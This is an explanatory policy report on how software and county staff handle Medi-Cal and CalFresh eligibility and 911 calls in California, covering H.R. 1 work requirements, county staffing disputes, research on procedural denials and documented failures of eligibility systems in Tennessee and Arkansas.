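# Automation and human staff in Medi-Cal enrolment, food assistance and 911 dispatch

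## How benefits cases and 911 calls are handled

Medi-Cal is California's version of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and CalFresh is its version of SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Employees of the state's 58 counties decide who gets these benefits, while staff at 911 centres decide what help a caller gets. Both jobs consist mostly of asking people questions, checking the answers and applying written rules. Software now does part of that work. A mistake by staff or software can leave a household without food money or a patient without an ambulance.

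Medi-Cal covered roughly 14.7 million people in June 2025, according to the *Implementation Plan for New Federal Eligibility and Enrollment Changes under H.R.1* (2026) from the Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), which oversees the programme for the state. CalFresh reaches 5.5 million people in more than 3.3 million households, according to the California State Assembly's *Informational Hearing Agenda* (2026), and pays an average of $194 per person a month. The usual national estimate for 911 is about 240 million calls a year, with roughly 100,000 people employed to take them and send help. California handles more than 25 million of those calls at about 450 centres.

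### A benefits case, from form to renewal

People can apply online for both Medi-Cal and food assistance through BenefitsCal, the public website of CalSAWS (the California Statewide Automated Welfare System), where counties keep their cases. Someone who wants only health cover can apply instead through CalHEERS, the system that the Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) shares with Covered California, the state's insurance marketplace. At the county, an eligibility worker interviews applicants, checks evidence and decides cases. Often the worker must first find out what is missing from the application. In CalMatters' *Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 7 on Accountability and Oversight* (2026), the transcript of a March hearing, Trent Rohr, the head of San Francisco's Human Services Agency, said that 80 percent of the city's applications arrive online and that many of them are incomplete.

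The county has 30 days to decide the CalFresh half, or three days if the household qualifies for emergency service, according to CalFresh Guide's *After the household files its application*. Under one of the emergency tests in Alameda County's *CF Handbook 63 03.02*, a household qualifies if its gross monthly income plus liquid resources is less than its monthly housing costs plus utilities. An applicant with $900 of income, $200 in the bank and $1,400 of rent and utilities passes, since $1,100 is less than $1,400, and the county may then waive some of the required proof.

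CalFresh, unlike Medi-Cal, also requires an interview. Federal law reserves the interview and the final decision for merit staff, who are public employees under civil service rules. The county either schedules the interview or, according to CalFresh Guide's *Applicants and the interview*, opts into "on-demand" interviews by phone. Shasta County's *CalFresh Interview Process* describes the interview for applicants: the worker goes through the form, explains the rules, asks about gaps and requests any proof the county needs. Software has a small part at this stage. Under Santa Clara County's *Intake Interview Business Process*, it delivers appointment notices, and the worker can record a signature over the phone.

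The worker then gathers evidence. Another Santa Clara guide, the *Craig v. Bonta Process*, shows how workers do this in one kind of Medi-Cal review. The worker searches government databases and the client's other cases, then phones the client for whatever is still missing. If questions remain, the worker sends a written request and gives the client 30 days to reply. The worker enters the results in CalSAWS. In CalFresh cases, Los Angeles County's welfare department, DPSS, tells staff to leave a doubtful, unverified expense out of the calculation rather than deny the application over it.

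Once the facts are in place, the worker runs a rules engine, software that applies eligibility rules to the data in a case. The CalSAWS engine handles CalFresh. State law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes the county system the system of record for Medi-Cal but lets CalHEERS house the rules for the large group whose eligibility depends on taxable income. So our applicant's case passes through two engines.

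For CalFresh, the engine compares gross income with 200 percent of the federal poverty level ($31,300 a year for one person, in the California State Assembly's figures) and net income, after deductions, with 100 percent ($15,650). It then computes the monthly benefit:

benefit = maximum allotment for the household's size − 30 percent of net monthly income

This applicant, a single adult, qualifies for Medi-Cal if their income is below 138 percent of the poverty level, which was $21,597 in 2025. There is no benefit amount to calculate.

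Until 2021, CalHEERS finalised Medi-Cal results before the county worker saw them. DHCS's *Introduction to Eligibility Review through the Statewide Automated Welfare System* (2021) announced that from that June, results in certain cases would arrive marked "Awaiting Review" and become final only when the worker accepted them. In the letter's example, Person A applies at a county office on 3 August, and the worker sends the case to CalHEERS on 10 August. CalHEERS returns "conditionally eligible". The worker checks and authorises the case, and coverage runs from 1 August. If the income or household data were wrong, the worker would correct them and run CalHEERS again, then file a help-desk ticket if that did not fix the problem.

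Human review, in which a person checks a software output before it takes effect or on appeal, does not cover every case. It excludes applications that begin in CalHEERS, batch transactions, in which the two systems exchange cases in bulk, and denials of applications that began at the county, because DHCS reasoned that the worker already controls those denials. *Welfare and Institutions Code section 14015.5*, as published by Public.Law, also provides for fully electronic decisions when the original application contains enough information. Whether a county employee checks a Medi-Cal approval before it takes effect therefore depends partly on which website the applicant used.

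The county reports its decision in a notice of action, and the case then continues until its next review. According to the Food Bank of Contra Costa and Solano's *What to Expect After Applying for CalFresh*, households must file a report at six months, recertify at a year, and report changes within ten days. Recertification includes another interview.

Medi-Cal renewals, which are annual for everyone until the end of 2026, start with software. The state first attempts an automatic renewal, which officials call ex parte, by checking the case against data the government already holds. A county worker reviews the case and contacts the member only if those data are insufficient. Rohr put the share of automatic renewals at about 40 percent. The share had been higher after the pandemic, but DHCS reports that it fell back in July 2025 when temporary federal flexibilities ended. A member who misses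 the county's letter can lose coverage without being found ineligible. This is a procedural denial, in which a person is refused benefits or loses them over a missed step, such as a form or an interview.

### A 911 call, from pick-up to dispatch

When someone calls 911 from a mobile phone, the network routes the call to a 911 centre based on the position of the cell tower or, in newer systems, of the phone itself. The call taker who answers sees a phone number and a location on the screen. For a landline the location is a registered address, but for a mobile phone it is usually an estimate that may not include the flat or floor, so the call taker asks for the address and confirms it. In much of California, a police agency answers first and transfers medical calls to a fire or ambulance centre, where a second call taker may have to confirm the address again.

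Next the call taker asks what happened, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. Many centres use a scripted protocol, on cards or on a screen, in which each answer determines the next question. Together the answers produce a code for the type of problem and its urgency. One widely used protocol, the Medical Priority Dispatch System, ranks calls from Omega, the least urgent, through Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo, for immediate threats to life. If the father is not breathing, the call taker sends help before finishing the script. Treating an emergency as less urgent than it is is called under-triage. The opposite error, over-triage, ties up a crew that somebody else may need.

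The call taker types all this into the computer-aided dispatch system, which records incidents and tracks vehicles. The dispatcher, who assigns and directs the responders, sees the incident while the caller is still talking. The software matches the code to the centre's response plan (for a cardiac arrest, perhaps the nearest fire engine and a paramedic ambulance) and recommends suitable vehicles based on their last reported positions. The dispatcher accepts the recommendation or changes it, for example because a road is closed or a closer crew is about to leave a hospital, and alerts the crew. Meanwhile, the call taker coaches the son through chest compressions. In small centres, one person does both jobs.

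### Four kinds of automation

People use "automation" and "AI" to describe software with very different inputs and outputs, and these differences largely determine how the software fails.

A rules engine takes structured facts, such as household size, income and immigration status, and returns a decision or an amount. Kansas's welfare agency, DCF, says that running its engine can approve, deny or discontinue a case. The same facts always give the same answer, so a wrong answer means that the facts were wrong or that somebody programmed the rule wrongly. A programming error repeats in every case the rule applies to.

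A scripted bot copies data unchanged from one screen or file to another, keystroke by keystroke, as a clerk would. For example, it could copy wages from an employer database into a case record. It cannot detect whether the wages belong to another person with the same name unless its script includes that check.

Developers fit a predictive model to past cases with known outcomes. The model then uses the details of a new case to estimate the chance that a benefits case contains a payment error, or that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. Someone has to choose how high the estimate must be before staff act. Lowering that threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms, so some missed cases and false alarms are normal even when the software works as designed.

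A language model responds to text or speech by producing more text or speech, such as an answer to a question, a summary of a call or a draft notice. A voice agent is AI software of this kind that talks with callers. Both can produce fluent but false output, and both may give different answers to people who ask the same thing in different words.

Real systems combine voice agents, bots and rules engines. If a voice agent mishears "fifteen hours a week" as "fifty" and a bot files the number, the rules engine will apply the law correctly to the wrong number of hours. A worker who sees only the final result may approve it, and is more likely to do so because it came from a computer. This tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong is called automation bias.

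### What H.R. 1 changes, and when

H.R. 1, a federal law enacted on 4 July 2025, adds work requirements and more frequent renewals to Medicaid and tightens SNAP rules. The main dates for California come from the Assembly's agenda, DHCS's plan and CHBRP's *Timeline of H.R.1 and State Budget Impacts on Medi-Cal* (2026), which is current to November 2026. "Expansion adults" are people aged 19 to 64, mostly without children, who qualify for Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act's expansion.

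| Date | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | CalFresh | Narrower utility allowance; waivers of the work rules only where unemployment exceeds 10 percent |
| 1 April 2026 | CalFresh | About 72,000 refugees, asylees and other lawfully present immigrants lose eligibility |
| 1 June 2026 | CalFresh | Work rules begin |
| 1 October 2026 | CalFresh | Federal share of administrative costs falls from 50 to 25 percent; the counties' share rises from 15 to 22.5 |
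| 1 October 2026 | Medi-Cal | Federal funding for full coverage ends for many of the same immigrant groups |
| 1 January 2027 | Medi-Cal | Work requirements and six-month renewals begin for expansion adults; retroactive coverage shrinks from three months to one for them and two for others |
| 1 October 2027 | CalFresh | State begins to pay part of the benefits unless its payment error rate is below 6 percent |
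| 1 October 2028 | Medi-Cal | Copayments of up to $35 a service for expansion adults above the poverty level |
| 1 October 2029 | Medi-Cal | National check for enrolment in two states; federal penalties for payment errors above 3 percent |

The CalFresh work rules limit adults to three months of benefits in any three years unless they work or take part in a qualifying activity for 20 hours a week, or are exempt. The rules date from 1996, but California had not applied them at scale since before the 2008 recession. H.R. 1 extends them to people up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and drops the exemptions for veterans, homeless people and former foster youth. State officials counted about 954,800 people who might fall under the rules and expected some 665,000 to lose benefits. Los Angeles County's *Federal and State Policy Changes* (2026) listed the rules as in force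 by June. In October the state expanded the workforce programmes that count towards the hours, according to *California Takes Action to Help Eligible People Retain their CalFresh Food Benefits* (2026) from the Department of Social Services (CDSS), which oversees CalFresh.

Medi-Cal has never had a work requirement. From January, an expansion adult must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, at least half-time study, or a mix of activities totalling 80 hours. Income of $580 a month, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, also satisfies the rule. New applicants must comply in the month before they apply, and members in any one month of each six-month period. Exemptions include parents of children aged 13 and under and people who are "medically frail", such as those with disabling mental illness, addiction or other serious conditions. McCarthy,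 Garrett and Bradley (2026) reported in *Medi-Cal ACA Expansion Members Start to Receive Outreach Letters on H.R. 1* that DHCS is writing to about 4.8 million members about the new rules. CHBRP projects that 1.3 million people will lose Medi-Cal because of H.R. 1 by 2029–30, 1.1 million of them through the work requirements.

The January date now matters less because on 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, offered states a "hold harmless" period through 30 June 2027. During this period, states assess compliance without denying or ending anyone's coverage solely for failing the work test. California intends to use the period, according to DHCS (2026), with an automated process in CalHEERS that needs no action from county workers. Its use of the period depends on federal approval of a plan due by 11 December. A separate request to delay the requirements until July is still pending.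 Members must still complete their renewals and can still lose coverage on other grounds.

### Why the counties' work grows

Part of the increase comes from renewing members twice a year instead of once. If 40 of every 100 renewals go through automatically, staff handle 60 cases a year per 100 members with annual renewals and 120 with twice-yearly ones. DHCS warns that the new criteria may lower the automatic rate.

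The law now makes some facts relevant that are hard to confirm from data. Wage records show income, but they don't show whether someone is caring for an ageing parent. *Protecting Medi-Cal Coverage in the Face of H.R. 1* (Marquez, 2026) points out that medical claims might reveal the parent's illness but not who provides the care. Claims can also arrive too late, because providers generally have up to six months to submit them, which is as long as the new renewal period. Marquez directs the County Welfare Directors Association (CWDA), and the memo requests funding, but its central numbers rest on DHCS estimates. The state expected to clear 1.8 million of the 4.6 million expansion adults from data alone, and the other 2.8 million would need manual checks.

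The difficulty is clearest with homeless people. Homelessness alone does not qualify a person for an exemption in either programme, so a worker has to establish another ground, usually a medical one. Rohr told the March hearing that 82 percent of homeless Californians report serious mental illness at some point in their lives, but only about 24 percent receive treatment that would appear in the specialty claims data the state plans to search. In CalFresh, the worker can ask about possible grounds at the interview, and state officials expected interviews to identify about 110,000 exemptions that their data had missed. Medi-Cal has no interview, so counties have to contact the person separately, ask about health and daily functioning, and follow up on the documents.

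DHCS also expects more phone calls, fuller lobbies and more people losing coverage and reapplying. In *Preserve Health Care & Protect Medi-Cal from H.R. 1 Cuts*, CWDA sought money for about 2,000 more eligibility workers to handle the extra work, while counties are also paying a larger share of CalFresh administration costs. The grace period delays terminations for not meeting the work requirement until June 2027, but checks on compliance and exemptions still begin on 1 January.

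## What eligibility workers add to a benefits decision

In requesting more workers, CWDA assumes that much of the new work needs a person. The rules engine already does the calculation, but before that, workers find out which facts matter and whether they are right.

Eligibility workers often make mistakes. California's CalFresh payment error rate, which counts overpayments and underpayments, was 10.93 percent in the 2025 federal fiscal year, according to CWDA's *State Budget Update #4* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *County Administration and H.R. 1 Implementation* (2026) lists the most common causes: households that do not report a change in income, inaccurate housing costs, and administrators who are slow to act on new information. Software could therefore improve on staff decisions without being free of errors.

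### The tasks that call for judgement

An experienced eligibility worker notices when an applicant earned less than usual last month and asks why. The application form records the amount but not the reason, which can decide the case. The employer may have cut shifts, the applicant may have fallen ill, or a second job may have replaced the first and the income will soon rise.

Software can ask follow-up questions, either scripted by a programmer or improvised by a current language model. Getting the needed information is harder when only the applicant has it, because they may not know that it matters or may not want to tell a stranger. *Prevent Hunger & Protect CalFresh from H.R. 1 Cuts*, a fact sheet from the county directors' association (CWDA) and SEIU California, a union that represents eligibility workers, argues that one-on-one conversations build the trust that disclosure requires.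 That is plausible, but the fact sheet cites no test of whether people tell software less than they tell a county employee.

Workers also reconcile records that conflict. Suppose an employer database shows $3,000 for a quarter and the applicant's pay stubs show $400 a month. Both can be correct if a better-paid job ended halfway through the quarter. Software can flag the mismatch and can be programmed to prefer the newer document. Some of the difficulty comes from stale data. Homonoff and Somerville (2020) note in *Program Recertification Costs* that San Francisco's caseworkers could look up the state's quarterly wage records but did not use them to assess eligibility because the figures arrived too late. Faster reporting would fix that, but where no record explains the difference, someone would still have to obtain new evidence or decide whose account to believe.

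Some exemptions need more judgement than others. Software can apply exemptions based on age, as well as the federal exemption for people who earn at least $217.50 a week, which is 30 times the federal hourly minimum wage. States already grant some exemptions from data alone. Other exemptions require interpreting phrases such as "unfit for work". So does deciding whether someone had "good cause" for missing the required hours, which covers circumstances beyond their control, such as illness, a household emergency or a lack of transport. A language model can compare an applicant's story with these phrases and propose an answer. But reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases, so there may be no correct answer to program, and a public official still has to defend the decision if the applicant appeals.

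Eligibility workers also bring local knowledge. A worker may know which clinic will write a letter this week, which shelter keeps attendance records, or which nearby office already has a copy of the birth certificate. Marquez made this argument in May 2026 against a state plan to lend counties contract staff, saying they would not know the communities, the county systems or the clients. Most of this knowledge could be programmed but hasn't been. A county could put it in a directory, and a new employee with the directory might do better than one without it, though someone would have to keep it current. CWDA's argument relies on counties' descriptions of their work, not on a count of the cases that local knowledge settles.

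### An applicant with irregular hours

A hypothetical CalFresh applicant shows how these tasks combine. She is 52, lives alone and cleans offices through an agency for $17 an hour. In the four weeks before she applied, she worked 22, 6, 14 and 4 hours, or 46 in all. The work rule requires an average of 20 hours a week, so she is 34 hours short. Her average pay of $195.50 a week is also just below the $217.50 that would exempt her. She has had dizzy spells for about a year but has not seen a doctor about them.

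Her work pattern is common. *When "Work Requirements" Meet Real Life* (Renteria, 2026) cites a Public Policy Institute of California finding that six in ten adult CalFresh participants move in and out of jobs.

| | Data match | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Earnings for a past quarter, without hours | 46 hours in four weeks, down from about 25 a week in spring |
| Reason for the drop | Nothing | She refused shifts after nearly falling on a staircase |
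| Health | No disability benefit and no recent medical claims | Dizzy spells for a year, no diagnosis |
| Likely result | Subject to the rule and not meeting it | Possibly unfit for work, pending a statement |

The match contains no error. It returns nothing about her health because no clinician has recorded anything. A better algorithm run on the same databases would also return nothing, which makes this part hard to automate in principle. The state could, however, program the alert that her hours had fallen and the follow-up question about why.

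Federal rules let the county exempt a person who is obviously unfit for employment. Otherwise, the person can supply a statement from a doctor, nurse, social worker or similar professional, and it does not have to name a diagnosis. Dizzy spells are not obvious over the phone, so the worker explains what the statement must cover and suggests a clinic. The visit may be easier to pay for than the applicant expects, since an estimated 90 percent of CalFresh enrollees also have Medi-Cal, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

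If the clinician decides that she can work, good cause might excuse a month when illness kept her from her usual hours, provided the absence is temporary and she keeps the job. If it does not, she has to make up the 34 hours through other work, volunteering or a workforce programme.

A hurried interview could miss all this. If the worker asks only whether she is disabled, she will probably say no. Under state guidance, workers should therefore screen for exemptions at application and recertification, when a client reports a change or loses an exemption, when hours drop, and before benefits stop. State officials projected that interviews would find 110,000 exemptions, but nobody has yet published a count of those found. People whose exemptions workers miss have little time before they could lose benefits. ABC7 San Francisco's *17,000 SF residents facing SNAP cuts* (2026) reported at the start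 of September, three months after the rules began, that people in the city could begin to lose theirs.

### What a compulsory interview costs

The same applicant could also lose her benefits by missing the interview. In 2018–19, Los Angeles County denied 33.7 percent of all SNAP applications because of missed interviews and found only 6.5 percent ineligible, according to *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Some of those who missed the interview would have been ineligible, so the first figure overstates how many eligible people were refused.

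The county's usual procedure made this result more likely. The county picked a time for the call without consulting the applicant and notified them by post. A caseworker then called up to three times within the scheduled window, and an applicant who missed the calls had to rebook through a call centre.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2022), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested an alternative with the county between October 2020 and May 2021, using 64,711 applications made through GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America. They randomly chose three quarters of the applicants to receive a text or email with a phone number they could call when it suited them to be interviewed immediately. The other quarter got the standard message. The county scheduled an ordinary interview for everyone, so applicants who didn't call the number still had one.

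Within five days, the county had approved 27 percent of the applicants who received the phone number and 14 percent of the rest. By the 30-day deadline, it had approved 55 and 49 percent, a difference of 6.2 percentage points after adjustment for the applicants' characteristics. Of those offered the line, 53 percent called it. If the offer helped only the callers, it raised their approval rate by about 12 points (6.2 ÷ 0.53). The gap later narrowed as people in the comparison group reapplied or completed late applications, but after five months participation was still 2.8 points higher among those offered the line. The increase came entirely from applicants whom the researchers estimated to be eligible.

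This is evidence for contact with staff and against fixed appointments. Callers still spoke to a caseworker, for about half an hour on average, after waiting only two and a half minutes. The county had to staff the line well enough to keep waits that short. The experiment cannot show how much caseworkers helped, because nobody in it could be approved without an interview.

Giannella and colleagues cite an earlier study in which abolishing the interview left the approval rate unchanged. They attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Some people are no longer denied for missing a call, while others are denied because no worker has helped them fix a complicated application. They also cite research in which removing personal help reduced participation, as when Indiana replaced caseworkers with call centres and software.

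A cleaner test of the deadline comes from San Francisco, where Homonoff and Somerville studied 39,702 annual recertifications between November 2014 and November 2016. Caseworkers sorted the cases by ID number and assigned interview dates in rotation, so whether a household got an early or late date in the month was largely random. Everyone had to finish by the last day of the month, so a household with an early date had weeks to rebook a missed interview or find a pay stub, while one with a late date might have had a few days.

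Each day's delay in the interview date lowered the chance of recertifying by 0.38 percentage points. That adds up to about 11 points between the first and last dates of the month, compared with an overall success rate of 48 percent. Later dates made people less likely to complete any interview but no more likely to miss their first one, which suggests they lacked time for a second try.

Most of these households seem to have still been eligible. Of the cases that failed recertification, 46 percent were back on the programme within 90 days, and 96 percent of those had wages below the gross income limit, almost the same share as among households that recertified on time. Three quarters of the households that failed because of a late date returned within the year, and the average loss across that whole group, including those that did not return, was almost $600 in benefits. *The Financial Consequences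 of Being Denied Benefit Access*, a later paper by Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, linked SNAP records to credit reports and found that process-related denials increased debt and missed payments.

The interview in San Francisco was meant to help people with forms and documents, not to decide their eligibility, yet people who missed it lost their benefits. Software can send the voicemails and text messages that appeared to offset part of the harm from late interview dates. A caseworker is more useful for sorting out the pay stubs once the household calls.

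*Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, examines what happens when people lose access to staff at Social Security offices, who help them file claims for federal disability benefits. It compares areas whose nearest office closed with areas whose nearest office closed later. After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. The success rate of the remaining applications therefore dropped by roughly 7 percent (0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 0.93), which suggests that closures deterred more strong claims than weak ones, that applicants did worse without help, or both. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey.

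Disability claims need far more medical evidence than CalFresh applications, so the 16 percent figure can't be applied to CalFresh. Deshpande and Li also did not test whether good software could have replaced the offices. But their result fits the two California studies. Staff help people who can reach them when needed, but people are worse off when one missed appointment ends their case.

### How many workers H.R. 1 requires

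Counties and the state spent the first half of 2026 arguing over how much of this contact to pay for. They largely agreed on the number of people affected, since the California State Association of Counties (2026) took those figures from the state's own estimates. They disagreed about the minutes. The sum is simple:

workers = cases × hours per case ÷ hours a worker spends on cases in a year

For CalFresh, CDSS allowed 79 extra minutes per affected client each year: 9 to explain the rules aloud, 32 to confirm working hours, and 38 for a last screening before benefits stop. *Prevent Hunger & Protect CalFresh from H.R. 1 Cuts & Risks* (Marquez, 2026) asked for 3.9 to 4.25 hours, including those 79 minutes, so that workers could screen for exemptions several times and help people document their hours. For Medi-Cal, Marquez asked for 3.5 hours per client for the work rules and another 1.2 hours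 for the second renewal. The table assumes that a full-time worker spends 1,700 hours a year on cases.

| Estimate | Cases | Extra time per case | Total hours | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalFresh, CDSS | 954,800 | 79 minutes | 1.3 million | 740 |
| CalFresh, CWDA | 954,800 | 3.9 hours | 3.7 million | 2,200 |
| Medi-Cal, CWDA | 2.8 million | 4.7 hours | 13.2 million | 7,700 |

The first row is somewhat too high, because only clients who are about to lose benefits need the last 38 minutes. The other two rows are harder to reconcile with CWDA's public requests for 400 CalFresh workers and about 2,000 Medi-Cal workers. Even the 2.6 hours that CWDA wanted added to the state's CalFresh allowance would require about 1,460 workers. In an interview with vonKaenel in *H.R. 1's impact on Medi-Cal, CalFresh, and county eligibility offices*, Marquez gave a different figure of roughly one additional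 hour per client per year. For 2.8 million people, that comes to about 1,650 workers, much closer to the 2,000 requested for Medi-Cal.

CWDA's budget figures suggest an explanation. It asked the state for $57.9 million a year for CalFresh after the first year. The state pays 52.5 percent of administrative costs under the new formula, so the total would be about $110 million a year. At CWDA's cost of $159.13 per worker hour, which evidently includes overheads, that would pay for 693,000 hours, or 408 workers. Similarly, the long-run Medi-Cal request of $497.5 million a year would pay for about 1,840 workers at the same hourly cost, but the $1.31 billion requested for 2027–28 would pay for more than 4,800. The headline numbers therefore seem to describe the permanent staff that counties would need after the peak, when many of the affected people will have left the programmes, while the hours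 per client describe the peak itself.

Neither side had timed the work. CWDA surveyed its member counties. It asked those that had run work requirements before how much longer the new ones would take, and asked the others what they would need to start. CDSS relied on a 2023 survey of counties. By then, only six counties, all in the Bay Area, had applied the CalFresh time limit since the Great Recession. CDSS also treated most exemption screening as part of the ordinary work on a case, for which its formula already allows about four and a half hours a year. CWDA replied that the survey had no question about how long thorough screening takes.

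Both sides also had money at stake. CWDA's members would receive the funds, and SEIU California, whose members would do the work, lobbied with them. In their joint letter, *FY 2026-27 Governor's Budget Misses Opportunity to Protect Low-income Californians' Access* (2026), the two groups credited county staff with much of the rise in CalFresh participation, from 66 percent of eligible people in 2014 to 81 percent in 2022. The state faced a deficit, which gave it a reason to prefer a low estimate. The governor's January budget included $78.4 million to administer the CalFresh work rules, then subtracted $78.6 million because fewer people would be on the programme. In effect, the savings from people expected to lose benefits would cover the cost of workers who might have helped them keep those benefits. The January budget added nothing for Medi-Cal, although officials promised to return to the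 question in May.

The Legislative Analyst's Office had less to gain from either answer. It calculated that the CalFresh money would pay for a little over half an hour of staff time with each person subject to the rules, and about the same again with those close to losing benefits. It expected some people who met the requirements to lose benefits over paperwork, and it thought more staff time could help. But it mainly advised automating verification and connecting every available data source, because cases go wrong at steps that depend on manual checks. Marquez told vonKaenel, "You cannot automate your way out of this problem," but the two positions are compatible for an applicant like the one above. Better data would clear thousands of easier cases and leave more time for hers, though it would not reveal her dizzy spells. The number of workers counties need will depend on how many cases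 resemble hers, and the Office recommended that any extra money be temporary until that was clearer.

In May the governor offered $262 million for Medi-Cal, all of it for one year. Counties would receive $229 million directly. At CWDA's hourly cost, that would cover about half an hour with each of the 2.8 million people. The other $33 million would pay for the contract staff. Marquez objected that counties cannot hire permanent employees with money that runs out in a year, and that county workers would have to correct the contractors' mistakes.

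The final budget in June went much further, with $197 million for Medi-Cal administration and $223 million for CalFresh (California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, 2026). Legislators rejected the contract staff and capped counties' own CalFresh contributions for three years, sparing them most of the increase in their share. With federal matching funds, the part of the Medi-Cal money meant for H.R. 1 comes to about $659 million, slightly more than CWDA's revised first-year request of $630 million. The CalFresh money is available until June 2029 and roughly equals three years of CWDA's requests, before subtracting a $42.9 million cut to the base budget.

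Counties won most of the money they sought for 2026–27, but not the permanent funding. When CWDA described the deal, it was still unsure how long the Medi-Cal money had to last, and its request for the following year is twice as large. The deal requires the state to publish Medi-Cal figures on automatic renewals, procedural denials and the reasons people fail the work rules. It also lets CDSS demand CalFresh data from counties within 60 days.

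## How automated eligibility systems wrongly deny or end benefits

The Medi-Cal figures that California must now publish could reveal software faults early. Elsewhere, agencies have usually learned of such faults through appeals, lawsuits or federal inquiries, after thousands of people had lost benefits or money. Most of the software was ordinary rule-based code, and faults have occurred at every stage of a case.

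### Renewing households instead of people

Medicaid's income limits are usually higher for children than for parents, so a pay rise can disqualify a mother while her children still qualify. States are therefore supposed to attempt automatic renewal for each household member separately.

When states resumed renewals in 2023 after a three-year pandemic pause, many of their systems ran the automated eligibility check once for the whole household. Suppose a mother of two earns $3,000 a month, and the limits are $2,500 for her and $4,500 for the children. If the system checks each person separately, it renews the children and sends a form about the mother alone. If it checks the household as a whole, nobody is renewed because her income is over her limit, and the state sends a form covering all three. If she doesn't return it, perhaps because she knows she earns too much, the children lose coverage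 even though the state already has data showing that they qualify.

On 30 August 2023, CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, wrote to every state requiring it to report whether its system had this fault. Three weeks later, 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had reported that it did, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). In the letter, CMS attributed the fault to a programming error, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. Affected states had to stop procedural terminations for the people at risk unless the states could protect those people another way.

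The figure of 500,000 was an estimate. America's Essential Hospitals, an association of hospitals that treat many low-income patients, reported that states were still determining exactly who was affected and that a CMS official expected repairs to take several months. CMS could not tell CBS News how many of the 500,000 were children. But once CMS had described the error, states could search their records for cases that matched.

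### Missing data in Tennessee

Tennessee's software had rules for every category of eligibility but did not reliably load the facts those rules needed. The consulting firm Deloitte built the system, TEDS, for the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, which launched it statewide in 2019. Thirty-five children and adults sued, and in August 2024, after a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes the software's faults in unusual detail.

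People who receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, get TennCare automatically. Some still qualify after a rise in another Social Security benefit ends their SSI. The rules engine must exclude some or all of their Social Security income, which it can do only if the case includes a marker of their past SSI. For months TEDS loaded these markers inconsistently. TennCare did not fix the problem for two of the markers, those for disabled adult children and for certain widows and widowers, until April 2023.

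Michael Hill qualified for Medicaid as a disabled adult child, a category in which none of his Social Security income counts. When TennCare moved his data into its eligibility system, TEDS, the conversion put him in a different category, which ignores only the cost-of-living increases since a person lost SSI. Suppose, using invented figures, that he received $1,400 a month, including $250 from those increases, and the limit was $800. His countable income should have been zero, but in the wrong category it would be $1,150, so TEDS would find him over the limit even though its arithmetic was correct. His sister appealed in May 2019, and lawyers sent in evidence of the right category ten days later. TennCare conceded the mistake in April 2020.

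Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, was still receiving SSI when TennCare told her she did not qualify under any eligibility category. The questionnaire it sent her before ending her coverage did not ask about SSI. She appealed, then reapplied twice, and the system rejected both applications for the same incorrect reason. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment during that time. TennCare later restored her coverage retroactively.

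The move to TEDS also sorted some people into the wrong households. DiJuana Davis's family shared an old case number with another family, so the conversion merged the two families and TennCare's letters went to the wrong address. When nobody replied, TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children, and she missed an operation that TennCare had approved. TennCare had no way to identify the other people it had missorted and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

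Staff made mistakes too. One employee looked for Patrick Guyton's marker in its usual place and did not look elsewhere when it was missing. His mother had written the correct category on a form, but this did not help. In August 2023 a worker mistakenly ended benefits without notice for Curtis Amos, a paralysed man who needs 11 hours of nursing a day. TennCare's director argued that the software was designed to test every category and that bad data, worker error and other defects explained the wrong results. The judge answered that the agency was responsible for all of these problems.

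The number of people who wrongly lost coverage is uncertain. More than 179,000 received notices that cited a 95-page compendium of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision, but many of those decisions may have been right. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals, and it resolved 84 percent of them for the appellant without a hearing. Some of those people had probably just supplied a missing document, so the figure does not measure software error.

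TennCare began rechecking lost SSI with the Social Security Administration in 2020, after cases like Caudill's and more than a year after launch. The judge wrote that the agency "sat on its hands for months", a passage quoted in the National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024). The judge sent the parties to mediation, and Crenshaw (2024) made clear in a September order that the ruling was not yet final. The Tennessee Justice Center brought the case, and its page *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* says a hearing on remedies will follow if mediation fails.

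Other states may have related problems. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, cited an investigation by KFF Health News and Fortune that found that about 25 states use similar Deloitte systems. But states configure these systems separately, so a defect in Tennessee's may not exist in the others.

### A formula for hours of care in Arkansas

A decision about how much help to give can be harder to check than a yes-or-no decision. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled and elderly people on a Medicaid home-care programme and used their judgement to set each person's weekly hours of care. The state then replaced their judgement with a formula. Nurses still asked the questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a group, which determined their hours.

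Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher reported her case in The Verge in 2018, in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*. The nurse who assessed her could not say which answers had caused the cut. Changing a few answers could move a person into another group. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing. The answer was literally true, but it could lower the score of someone who needed more help.

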